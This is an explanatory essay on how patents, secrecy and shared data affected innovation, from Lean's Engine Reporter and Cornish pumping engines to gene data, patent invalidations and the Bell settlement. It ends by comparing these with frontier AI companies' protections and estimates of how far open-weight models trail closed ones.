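In 1811 the mine manager Joel Lean began measuring engines, including three pumping engines at the Dolcoath mine. His son John later recalled that one had a duty of 13 million and the other two 8 million each. Watt engines in Cornwall had averaged about 17 million in 1798, and a good Newcomen engine could reach 8 million. John blamed careless engineers and enginemen, and said that much of the mine flooded every winter. He was defending the family business of inspecting engines, so he had a reason to exaggerate how bad the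 earlier years were.

Even so, the neglect is easy to explain. Under the royalty, Boulton & Watt, who understood the engines better than anyone, earned a share of what the mines saved on coal. After 1800 the mines kept all the savings, but no expert's income depended on them.

### Lean's Engine Reporter

In 1811 a group of Cornish mine managers, known as captains, decided to publish the performance of their engines every month. They wanted to identify the best designs quickly and make the engineers compete. Joel Lean, a respected captain, measured the engines. His first three reports appeared in a local newspaper, the *West Briton*, and later ones came out separately from 1812 as *Lean's Engine Reporter*. He died in September 1812, but his family carried on the work for most of the century, and the last issue appeared in 1904.

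Mine owners paid the reporter a small sum, and each mine's captain decided whether to enter an engine. The monthly table covered 16 engines in April 1812 and 62 in April 1840. It listed each engine's cylinder size, the load on the piston, the depth and width of the pumps, the coal burned, the number of strokes, the duty and the engineer in charge.

Lean calculated duty by multiplying the weight of water lifted per stroke, the length of the pump's stroke in feet and the number of strokes in the month, then dividing by the bushels of coal burned. For example, an engine that lifts 60,000 pounds of water 8 feet per stroke, makes 250,000 strokes in a month and burns 3,000 bushels has a duty of 40 million foot-pounds per bushel.

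A mechanical counter in a locked box recorded each engine's strokes. Only the reporter held the key, and nobody was known to have picked the lock. The other figures were less reliable. Lean calculated the weight of water from the size of the pumps, as if they were always full, but trials on three engines showed that they lifted 4, 7.6 and 13.5 per cent less. Coal was measured by the bushel, a unit of volume, and the weight of a bushel varied from 88 to 98 pounds among 31 mines.

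Errors of this size could decide a contest between two engineers, but they are too small to explain the gains of the next thirty years. The mines' accounts also show large savings. Dolcoath's spending on coal fell from about £11,200 in 1811 to £4,600 in 1823, even though the mine had more steam engines by then and coal was only slightly cheaper.

Engineers used the tables to choose designs. Nuvolari, in *Collective Inventions*, gives the example of cylinder size. In 1839 the Leans showed that average duty rose with the diameter of the cylinder up to about 80 inches and then fell. Twenty years later the engineer James Sims recommended 85 inches, and two engines rather than a larger one if a mine needed more power. Mines did move towards cylinders of that size, but there were other reasons too. Deeper workings needed more powerful engines, and engineers earned more from larger cylinders because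 they typically charged a guinea per inch of diameter for a new one.

The tables left out two of the most important facts about an engine. They did not list steam pressure until the late 1840s, and they never listed the point in the stroke at which the valve cut off the steam. Engineers learned these things by visiting each other's engines and writing letters.

The historian Bridget Howard doubts that the captains had such public-spirited aims. She thinks Arthur Woolf came up with the reports to advertise his compound engine, and that Thomas Lean, John's brother, favoured him. The brothers published separate reports from 1827 to 1831, and she suspects they had quarrelled over honesty. Nuvolari compared the duty of the engines that John took with him for the four months before and after the split, and found no major change. An important trial in 1825 also went against Woolf's design, which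 is hard to explain if he controlled the results.

### Trevithick's engine of 1812

In 1812 Richard Trevithick put up a pumping engine at the Wheal Prosper mine that became the model for the "Cornish engine". Nuvolari calls it simply a Watt single-acting engine, meaning one in which steam drives the piston in one direction only, using high-pressure steam. The cycle of a Cornish engine has four steps:

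1. The piston starts at the top of the cylinder. High-pressure steam enters above it, while the space below is open to the condenser. Steam and vacuum together drive the piston down, and the beam lifts the heavy pump rods at its other end.
2. Early in the stroke a valve shuts off the steam. The steam already in the cylinder expands and completes the stroke.
3. At the bottom, another valve opens a passage between the two ends of the cylinder, so the pressure above and below the piston becomes equal. The weight of the pump rods pulls the piston back up, and as the rods descend they force water up the shaft.
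4. The passage closes, the used steam below the piston goes to the condenser, and the next stroke begins.

The steam pushes the piston violently at the start of the stroke, then more weakly as it expands. This uneven force did not matter much in a mine, where the engine only had to get the heavy rods moving, but it meant that millowners could not copy the cycle directly.

Trevithick did not patent this engine, so others were free to copy it. He took out five patents for other steam inventions, so he was not against patents in general. He also spent 1816 to 1827 in South America, where he could not have policed imitators.

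### How far duty rose, and why

Most of the first engines reported had a duty of about 20 million. According to *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, the average was 28 million in 1821 and the best engine did 47 million. By the early 1840s the average was above 50 million and the best engines did more than 100 million. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, dates the end of the rapid gains to about 1846. Both the average and the best duty then fell during the 1850s. Individual engines show what lay behind the rise:

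| Date | Engine | Duty (millions) | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1811 | Three pumping engines at Dolcoath | 8, 8 and 13 | Poor upkeep |
| 1814–15 | Stray Park, Dolcoath | Just over 30 | Boulton & Watt's low-pressure design |
| 1816 | New engine at Dolcoath | Over 40 | High-pressure steam in one cylinder |
| 1818 | Woolf's engine, Wheal Abraham | 65 in a three-day trial | High-pressure steam in two cylinders |
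| Mid-1820s | Samuel Grose's engine, Wheal Hope | Over 60 | Insulation |
| Late 1820s | Grose's engine, Wheal Towan | Over 80 | Better insulation |
| 1835 | William West's engine, Fowey Consols | 125 in a trial | Many small refinements |

The Stray Park engine performed at nearly twice the 1798 average with low-pressure steam. Boulton & Watt had built few better engines in Cornwall, so most could not have matched it, but its record suggests that some of the early gains came from maintaining old engines properly.

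High-pressure steam produced the next rise. Woolf, who had patented his compound engine in 1804, returned to Cornwall from London in 1812, and for some years his engines had the best results. They lost efficiency with use because their two cylinders were hard to keep steam-tight, and because the tubes of their cast-iron boilers clogged with minerals and burned out. In 1825 the Wheal Alfred mine tested one of his compound engines against a single-cylinder engine of comparable power. Both reached a duty of about 42 million, but the single-cylinder engine was cheaper to build and maintain, so it became the standard.

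Samuel Grose then raised duty by wrapping the cylinder, boiler and pipes to keep in the heat. Keeping the cylinder as hot as the steam was the first principle in Watt's 1769 specification, so Grose was applying an old idea more thoroughly. Woolf soon copied him. In October 1827 he moved the single-cylinder engine from Wheal Alfred to another mine and insulated it the same way, and its duty rose from a little over 40 million to more than 60 million.

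The historian Donald Cardwell concluded, from a calculation that Nuvolari reports, that higher steam pressure contributed less to the gain than the many small improvements did. The largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ is the temperature of the steam and T₂ that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. With a condenser at 15°C, this limit is 22.8 per cent for Watt's steam at 100°C and 31.5 per cent for the steam at Fowey Consols, at about 148°C. The limit therefore rose by about 40 per cent, but the duty of the Fowey Consols engine was more than four times that of Watt's best.

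This calculation probably understates the effect of pressure. The limits apply to perfect engines, and Watt's engine was much further from its limit than the Cornish engine because low-pressure steam cannot usefully expand very far. If friction and an imperfect vacuum again take away 9 pounds per square inch, a given weight of steam at 55 pounds, expanded fourfold, does about 2.6 times as much useful work as Watt's steam expanded twofold. That would raise an engine's performance from 17 million to about 44 million, most of the way to the average of the early 1840s. From the 1830s on, Cornish engines usually ran at close to this pressure, about 40 pounds above the atmosphere.

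However, although high-pressure steam was available from 1812, average duty took about thirty years to pass 50 million. Sims remembered "many sleepless night" spent repairing engines and boilers that broke under the stronger steam. In the early 1820s engineers had to strengthen the pump rods and other moving parts before they could cut off the steam earlier in the stroke. Boilers and valves also needed improving, and no single inventor did most of this work.

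### Why rivals shared what they knew

The economist Robert Allen introduced the term collective invention in 1983 to describe ironmasters in Cleveland, in north-east England, who told competitors how their blast furnaces were built and how well they worked. Nuvolari argues that Cornwall is another clear example and gives three conditions that made sharing worthwhile there.

Engineers learned far more from the results of dozens of engines than from their own, partly because they had no reliable theory to guide them. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory of heat to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, when the best Cornish engines had already passed 80 million. Engineers could only make small changes to a good existing design and see what happened, and some faults appeared only after an engine had run day and night for months.

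The way the mines were owned also encouraged them to share engine improvements. Investors usually divided a mine into 64 shares, and many held shares in several mines. If one of their mines developed a better engine and another copied it, they gained from both. Cheaper pumping also raised the value of Cornish ore deposits in general.

The captains hired engineers as independent consultants to design and supervise particular engines, while separate foundries made the parts. Engineers depended on their reputations for work, and a high published duty advertised their skill. From 1811 to 1848, engineers with a higher best duty had more engines in the reports, but those with a higher average duty did not. One outstanding engine apparently helped a career more than consistently good ones, which gave ambitious engineers a reason to experiment.

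Cornish engineers also took out few patents. People living in Cornwall received 17 of the 1,135 British steam-engine patents granted from 1698 to 1852, or 1.5 per cent. The share is 1.85 per cent with the four that Woolf took out while working in London. On that count, Cornwall's share fell from 9.4 per cent before 1813 to 0.9 per cent afterwards, when its engineers were making their greatest advances.

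The fall in Cornish residents' share of patents exaggerates the change in their behaviour. They took out eight patents in the 115 years to 1812 and nine in the next forty, so they did not patent less often than before. Their share fell because patents taken out elsewhere rose from 120 to 998. The inventions they chose not to patent are better evidence of the change. Woolf did not patent the improved valve he invented in 1823, and Grose did not patent his insulation, although Davies Gilbert, the mathematician who had advised Trevithick, urged him to.

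Mine owners also avoided patented engines. When Woolf offered his compound engine for a share of the coal savings, as Boulton & Watt had done, most owners waited until his patent expired in 1818. Sims patented a compound engine in 1841, and the first one in Cornwall had the second-best duty in the reports, but few mines wanted it. These cases are good evidence that royalties slowed the spread of new engines in Cornwall. They are weaker evidence that patents discouraged invention, since Woolf had developed and patented his engine before he returned to Cornwall.

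### Did the reports cause the gains?

The reports began in 1811, and Trevithick's engine and Woolf's return followed in 1812. Cornish copper mining also expanded rapidly from about 1810 to 1840. Because these changes overlapped, the rise in duty is not enough to show that publishing the reports caused it.

Expensive coal explains why Cornish owners cared about efficiency, but not why the gains began in 1811, since coal had been expensive throughout the slack decade. Coal cost more in London than in Cornwall in the first half of the century, yet a London waterworks did not install a Cornish engine until 1838. Even then its managers insisted on a penalty if the engine failed to average 90 million over a year. High coal prices were evidently not enough. But London also lacked Cornwall's cluster of deep mines with dozens of pumping engines, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the monthly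 report.

The mining boom is a stronger explanation. New mines needed new engines, and each new engine let an engineer try something different. Duty rose while copper output was growing and fell after the industry declined. But the boom doesn't explain all of the improvement, because old engines improved too. Woolf's insulated engine, for example, was two years old when he moved it.

The pace of improvement is evidence that the reports helped. In Kitsikopoulos's fuel records, Newcomen's and Watt's engines each took about 25 years to start improving consistently. If high-pressure pumping engines had followed that pattern, their steady improvement would have started in the late 1830s, when their great advances were nearly over. Sharing results probably shortened the learning period. Cornish engineers also had decades of experience with Watt's engines by 1812, which must have helped.

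The published reports may also overstate how well Cornish engines performed, because the reported engines were not typical. In 1834 Thomas Lean counted 105 pumping engines at work in Cornwall. The reports covered 55 of them, including 12 of the 13 engines with cylinders of 80 inches or more but only 14 of the 42 with cylinders under 40 inches. Large engines usually had a higher duty, so the published average was too high for the county.

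The bias is too small to account for all of the gain. By 1838 the reports covered about 40 per cent of the engines. If those averaged 50 million and all the others did only 20 million, as most of the first reported engines did, the county's average would still have been 32 million, almost twice the 1798 average.

The decline in duty after the 1840s is hard to attribute to reduced reporting, because other things changed as well. *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* had predicted in 1844 that duty would fall if mines stopped publishing it, and by 1864 only 13 per cent of Cornish engines were in the reports. But Nuvolari mostly blames poorer coal and sloping shafts, which increased friction in the pumps. Engineers also deliberately gave up some efficiency because the sudden force of high-pressure steam wore out the machinery. One writer in the *West Briton* thought that above a duty of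 70 million, the extra repairs cost more than the coal saved was worth.

Part of the fall was probably not real. In 1847 William West, who thought that Lean's figures understated the duty of his engines, moved all of them to a rival publication. His engines had been well above average, so their departure would have lowered the published average even if every engine in Cornwall had worked as before.

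On balance, high-pressure steam made most of the improvement possible, and expensive coal and new mines gave engineers reasons and opportunities to use it. The reports probably helped by exposing neglect and quickly showing which changes worked. They could help in this way only because Watt's patent had expired and engineers were free to copy what they saw.

It is unclear how often other industries could have done the same. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks that collective invention needed unusual conditions and rarely lasted long. Nuvolari replies that it may also have occurred among American steamboat builders, Dutch millwrights and the silk makers of Lyon. In 1855 steam users in Manchester tried to follow the Cornish example by founding an association to report on the safety and efficiency of their boilers. It had little success, as its published results identified firms only by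 number and few joined. Secrecy and patents coexisted with rapid innovation in the Birmingham metal trades, where most inventions were new designs for consumer goods rather than successive improvements to one machine.

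## What do better-measured cases of exclusivity and secrecy show?

Steam is a single case, and nobody can observe a Britain in which Watt's patent lapsed in 1783, so every estimate of the delay rests on a guess about what engineers would otherwise have built. Economists have found other cases that allow a better comparison. In some, one firm controlled certain inventions while similar ones stayed free for anyone to use. In others, the control ended for reasons that had little to do with the inventions.

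### Why the effect can go either way

An exclusive right raises the reward for a first invention, but it also raises the cost of improving that invention or building new products on it. That cost matters most in fields where nearly every new product depends on earlier ones.

Even there, the right need not stop anyone, because the owner can sell licences. The legal scholar Edmund Kitch argued in 1977 that a patent can help, since the owner can direct improvements and keep rivals from wasting effort on the same improvement. In 1995 the economists Jerry Green and Suzanne Scotchmer showed that if the owner and the improver bargain efficiently, worthwhile improvements still go ahead, because both sides gain by agreeing on a fee. So if a patent blocks an improvement that would have profited both, the bargaining must have failed.

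Galasso and Schankerman (2014), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, use a simple model to show how that happens. Suppose an improvement costs £100 to develop and is worth either £110 or £190. An engineer who could develop it knows its value, but the patent owner doesn't. The owner names a fee, which the engineer can accept or refuse. The engineer would pay £10 for either kind of improvement, but £90 only for the more valuable kind. If the owner thinks the two kinds are equally likely, asking £90 brings in £45 on average, compared with £10 from the lower fee. The owner therefore asks £90, and half of the worthwhile improvements, those worth £110, are never made.

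Without a patent, the engineers need no permission, but both may develop the same improvement. Each then has an even chance of winning the rights to it, and on average both lose money, so in the model each invests only some of the time. With these numbers, at least one of them goes ahead 99.7 per cent of the time on the valuable improvement and 33 per cent of the time on the other, an average of 66 per cent. Here the patent does harm. But if the owner believes that only one improvement in twenty is worth £190, asking £90 would bring in £4.50 on average. The owner asks £10 instead, and every improvement goes ahead, compared with 36 per cent without the patent.

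### Genes behind a contract

The race to sequence the human genome gave economists a good comparison between open and restricted data. The Human Genome Project, a public effort begun in 1990, required its laboratories to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. Celera, a private firm formed in 1998, published an incomplete draft in 2001. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research, but firms that wanted to sell products based on them had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although it was public knowledge that the Human Genome Project would cover the same genes by 2003.

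Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced with 2,851 others that entered the public domain in 2001. The table shows what scientists and companies had done with them by 2009. Its last two columns give the shortfall for Celera's genes as a percentage of the average for all genes, before and after adjusting for how much scientists published on each gene from 1970 to 2000.

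| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes | Raw shortfall | Adjusted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 40% | 15% |
| Some evidence of a link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% | 36% | 35% |
| Well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 33% | 21% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 38% | 23% |

The adjustment matters because the public project had targeted genes with known medical value first, which left Celera with less promising ones. Adjusting for this removes more than half of the shortfall in publications. Williams summarizes the effect as a reduction of 20 to 30 per cent, which fits the diagnostic tests better than the publications. She also estimates that Celera's terms prevented about 1,400 publications and 40 diagnostic tests, but those figures are based on the raw gap. The adjusted gap gives about 550 publications and 24 tests.

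Her most convincing comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier publications do not predict which it re-sequenced first. Publications on each group rose in the year it became freely available. But for years afterwards, a smaller share of the genes released in 2003 had a known link to a trait. The data are consistent with each extra year under Celera's control leaving knowledge of a gene permanently a year behind, though they cannot rule out a smaller setback.

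Williams gives several reasons why licensing did not prevent this. Firms usually negotiated with Celera after making a discovery, when they had already spent the money and could no longer threaten to drop the project. A firm that negotiated earlier had to reveal its idea to Celera, which was developing gene-based products itself. Even academics hesitated, and one scientist was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

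Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead, so total research may have fallen by less than these figures suggest. The study also doesn't measure how Celera's entry affected the speed of sequencing. After the firm announced its plans, the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credit the competition for the faster pace. If they are right, the prospect of exclusive rights brought the whole genome forward by up to two years, which could easily outweigh a delay of a year or two on 6 per cent of its genes.

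Patents on genes produced a different result. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-on Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams compared genes claimed in successful US patent applications with genes claimed in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. They found no measurable effect on later research or products with either method. Patents could still have seriously blocked work on a few valuable genes even if the average effect was close to zero, but the contrast with Celera is striking because both cases concern genes.

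Access may explain the difference, since a patent restricts what people do with a gene but publishes the sequence, whereas Celera's contract restricted the data. Williams cites surveys of biomedical researchers by John Walsh and colleagues, which found that limits on access to materials, data and software did change the projects scientists chose. She also reports a study by Fiona Murray and colleagues of genetically engineered mice on which the chemical firm DuPont held short-term rights. When those rights ended, citations to papers on the mice rose by 20 to 40 per cent relative to papers on other mice.

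### Large owners and small followers

Patent cases in the United States let researchers compare many industries. One court, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, hears all patent appeals, and a computer assigns three judges to each case at random. Some judges strike down patents more readily than others, so luck partly decides which patents survive. Galasso and Schankerman used this to estimate how follow-on innovation changes when a patent is struck down. They measured follow-on innovation by citations in later patents, because applicants must cite a relevant earlier patent even if a court has struck it down.

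Citations to a patent rose by about 50 per cent on average after a court invalidated it. The rise began only after two years, which suggests that it reflects new inventions and not just publicity from the case. Most patents showed no detectable effect, however, and the average rise came from very large increases for a minority.

Invalidation raised citations by an estimated 320 per cent in medical instruments and biotechnology, 203 per cent in electronics and 178 per cent in computers, but had essentially no effect in drugs, chemicals and mechanical technology. The electronics figure is the least certain of these increases, since a separate estimate using only electronics patents was not statistically significant. Galasso and Schankerman also looked at clinical trials and requests for regulatory approval for drugs and medical instruments, and found the same difference between the two fields.

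They explain the pattern by the number of agreements an improver has to negotiate. A new computer combines many patented parts, often with different owners, and one failed negotiation can stop the product. A new drug usually involves only a few patents, so one or two agreements may be enough.

The size of the firms mattered even more. When a court struck down a patent belonging to a firm with more than about 100 recent patents, citations from firms with five or fewer rose by 520 per cent. No other combination of sizes showed a clear effect. Roughly a fifth of the patents belonged to large firms and half of the citing firms were small, so this one group accounts for the whole average increase (520 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 52 per cent). Large firms can settle disputes by trading licences with each other, but a small firm has few patents to offer in return.

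Galasso and Schankerman estimate that about a fifth of the rise in citations came from inventors who switched to the newly free technology from a similar one. A more basic limit is that the owners had made their inventions expecting protection, so cancelling their patents shows what the patents were blocking but not how many inventions there would have been without patents. Without patents, inventors might also have turned to work they could keep secret. Cornish engineers did share their results after 1811, but they had investors who gained when a neighbouring mine copied a good engine.

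A 1956 antitrust settlement required the Bell System, which ran most telephones in the United States, to license every patent it then held without charging royalties. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found a lasting increase in innovation building on Bell's patents, compared with closely matched patents from other owners, but only outside telecommunications.

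A working-paper version of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* puts the increase at 17 per cent and attributes it mainly to young and small companies. Another paper on the settlement, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, also finds 17 per cent for new patents in the affected technical classes, but only 7 per cent for citations to Bell's patents. The size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on the measure. These estimates also come from one company and one date, so anything else that favoured Bell's technologies after 1956 could have contributed.

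Opening Bell's patents helped only in fields where Bell did not also control the market, so it brought no gain in telecommunications. VoxEU's *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* explains that Bell's operating companies refused to connect any telephone that Bell's own manufacturing arm had not made. A rival could therefore use Bell's patents for free and still have no customers.

### Inventions kept secret by order

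The Second World War provides a measured case of secrecy. The US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications into secrecy, about one in every 25, to keep useful technology from the enemy. Inventors under an order received no patent and faced a fine and up to two years in prison if they disclosed the invention. The Office lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one filed in 1945 for only a few months.

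Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that difference to test whether the length of secrecy changed the gap in later citations between secret patents and others of the same type and year. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940. The difference came mostly from inventions that followed three or four years later, and it faded after that. Gross calls this a lost generation of follow-on invention. Inventors seem to have returned to the subject once they could read about it, whereas work on Celera's genes lagged for years.

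The orders also changed what firms worked on. Firms with a larger share of their applications in a technology under secrecy were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms. Firms with government research contracts showed no clear change, probably because they still had a customer and could ask permission to share an invention with suppliers. Gross also searched Du Pont's product catalogues for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About 10 per cent of the terms from patents never reviewed for secrecy appeared in the catalogues, but almost none from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions.

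The secrecy orders kept the technology out of view, as the government wanted. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. Because the technology was hidden, other inventors also built less on it.

The study's main weakness as evidence about trade secrets is that an order both hid the invention and denied the inventor a patent, so the results cannot show which of these discouraged further work. A company that chooses secrecy, by contrast, can usually keep selling its product and keep the profit. Patents also did not list citations until February 1947, so the count misses inventions that built on the secret ones before then. The effect on the country's total invention is unclear too, because the technologies with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war.

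Secrecy orders still exist but are rare. From 2005 to 2015 the Patent Office issued 1,171 among 5.8 million applications. In 2012 it asked for comments on extending them to protect "economic security", which would have used a military measure to preserve American firms' commercial leads. Firms and lobby groups objected that the change would deprive inventors of technical information and discourage research.

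### When exclusivity slows the next invention

Follow-on innovation suffered most when a large owner faced small firms that had little to trade, as in the court cases and among the firms that used Bell's patents. Small firms were also the most sensitive to wartime secrecy. Follow-on innovation also suffered when the owner controlled something that followers could not get elsewhere, such as Celera's data or DuPont's mice. The harm was greater when a product needed many separate licences.

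The effect was too small to detect where a product depended on only a few patents, as in drugs and chemicals, and where the patent left the underlying information public, as with genes. It was also absent among wartime contractors, who had an established relationship with the government that imposed the secrecy. Telecommunications equipment was another exception, because Bell's control of the network kept rivals out whether or not they could use its patents.

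Watt's patent has features of both groups. The specification was public, though vague, and Galasso and Schankerman find no blocking in mechanical technology. But Boulton & Watt was large for its trade, and engineers like Jonathan Hornblower were small followers who needed the condenser.

As a rough calculation, suppose the patent reduced work on better engines during the seventeen years that the Act of 1775 added, and that progress is proportional to work. If the reduction matched the one implied by the 17 per cent estimate for Bell, engineers lost about two and a half years of progress. Williams's 20 to 30 per cent gives three and a half to five years, and the average from the court cases gives almost six. These losses are far below the sixteen years that Boldrin and Levine suggest for high-pressure steam. The figure for small firms building on a large owner's patent would give about fourteen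 years, but only if small firms did nearly all the improving and Watt's patent hampered them as severely as modern patents do.

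## What protects an AI company's lead, and how fast do rivals catch up?

Boulton & Watt relied mainly on a patent that the courts would enforce, whereas a frontier AI company relies on several protections at once, none of which lets it forbid a rival to build the same thing.

### How companies stay ahead

Companies keep most of their training methods and data secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some are tuning tricks that fit into a few sentences, while others are training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold saving each year. At that rate, a company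 whose methods were a year out of date would need about three times as much computing power to get the same result.

Customers use a closed model only through the company's servers and never receive the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model immediately. Keeping the weights private also lets the company watch for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up those powers.

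AI companies' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, and some companies refuse to serve certain countries. These contracts bind only the people who agreed to them, and the company has to catch anyone who breaks them. A company can also hold back its best model or offer it only to chosen customers, so that rivals without access cannot train on its answers.

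The last protection is money, most of which goes on computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. Most of this computing power is used for experiments, not for training the models that customers use. A rich company would stay ahead for a while even if it published everything, so any estimate of how much secrecy helps has to allow for spending, although outspending rivals is not itself lead preservation.

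### Why patents have mattered little

A US patent application normally becomes public eighteen months after filing, and the patent often takes longer to be granted. Rivals are usually less than a year behind, so a method might be obsolete before its owner could sue anyone for copying it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, though others may stay valuable for years.

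An AI company that patented a training method would also have to publish it, and could rarely tell which rivals were using it. Boulton & Watt's men could recognise a condenser by looking over a wall, but a training method may leave no trace in the finished model.

The law also limits what AI companies can patent. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make the idea patentable. Companies can still patent particular technical processes, but distinguishing these from abstract ideas is about as hard as the question that divided the judges in Watt's 1795 case.

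Google's patent on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, could have been the most important AI patent. Google's researchers published the design in 2017, and the company patented it in the US in 2019. If Google had enforced this patent as Boulton & Watt enforced Watt's patent on the condenser, OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed its permission to build their models. Instead, both built on the design and became two of Google's strongest competitors.

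### How secrecy differs from Watt's patent

| | Watt's patent | An AI company's secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | The firm could stop a rival who had thought of the condenser alone | A rival may use anything it works out for itself |
| Duration | It ended in 1800, as everyone knew it would | It has no end date, but fails once the method leaks or someone else finds it |
| Disclosure | Anyone could read the specification, though it had no drawings | The company has no duty to publish the method, even eventually |
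| Territory | Britain only | It works everywhere, but contract terms are hard to enforce abroad |
| Enforcement | Injunctions and two trials, at a cost of about £10,000 | Guarding staff, documents and servers, and banning accounts |
| Competition | Nobody else could legally sell an engine with a separate condenser | Several companies sell models of similar ability, and others give theirs away |

The largest practical difference from Watt's patent is that AI companies may use what they discover independently. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other companies produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with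 limited public information. The owner of a patent as strong as Watt's could have stopped all of them until the patent expired.

A patent has an advantage over secrecy because it discloses the invention. Engineers could read Watt's specification from 1769 and knew when they would be free to use what it described, whereas an AI company may never reveal a method that nobody else finds. AI companies' terms of service resemble the contract on Celera's gene data, since both restrict how customers can use the information. But Celera was for a time the only source of its genes, while a customer who dislikes one AI company's terms can usually go to another.

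OpenAI and Google are probably best described as level from December 2025 on. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the lead passed from OpenAI to Google on 18 November 2025 and back to OpenAI on 11 December. Google retook it on 19 February 2026 and lost it two weeks later. Google's first gain was about 3.5 points, but the later changes were about one point or less, and the uncertainty of the scores usually spans ten points or more. Watt had no rival that close before 1800.

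New models also come out much more often than they used to. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI and Anthropic have between them released a new model every 51 days on average since coding agents became the main product. The average was 120 days when reasoning models were new and 213 days before that.

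### How far behind are open-weight models?

The gap between closed and open-weight models is the easiest to measure, because researchers can test both kinds. The main estimates are as follows:

| What the tests covered | Published | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined, by Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 |
| The same index | May 2026 | 4 |
| 9 public benchmarks, in a separate analysis | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
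| 8 private benchmarks, in the same analysis | 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| Cyber skills, by the UK's AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, by Epoch AI | September 2026 | 7 |
| Cyber skills, by Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI's May figure of four months is an average of the gaps it measured for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's top model was not significantly better. The gap is the time since that date.

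The size of the gap depends on the definition of "not significantly better". Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random resamplings of the benchmark results, and it counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these trials. If catching up instead requires a higher score, the average gap is six months.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how the stricter rule works. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 therefore matched the frontier of mid-November, five months earlier. The looser rule might also count it as having matched Gemini 3 Pro, which would make the gap shorter.

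The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind. In its October study, Epoch AI averaged almost three years of data and found a gap of 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, so four months is well within that range. The gap also varied a lot during those years. It closed in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model, and opened again that September, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

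Open-weight models compare less well with closed models on private benchmarks than on public ones. For each of 17 benchmarks, the analysts set a series of target scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model reached each target. For example, R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reached several targets on 20 January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached on 12 September 2024, a gap of 4.3 months. Since then the gap has grown on both kinds of benchmark.

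Open-weight models probably do worse on private tests because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. But some of the difference may be measurement error. Testers run the open-weight models on outside companies' servers to keep the questions private, and those servers sometimes run a model badly. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one supposedly private benchmark, which could have made its models look better than they were.

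In cyber security, the gap between frontier and open-weight models is roughly the time defenders have before anyone can download a model with today's attacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

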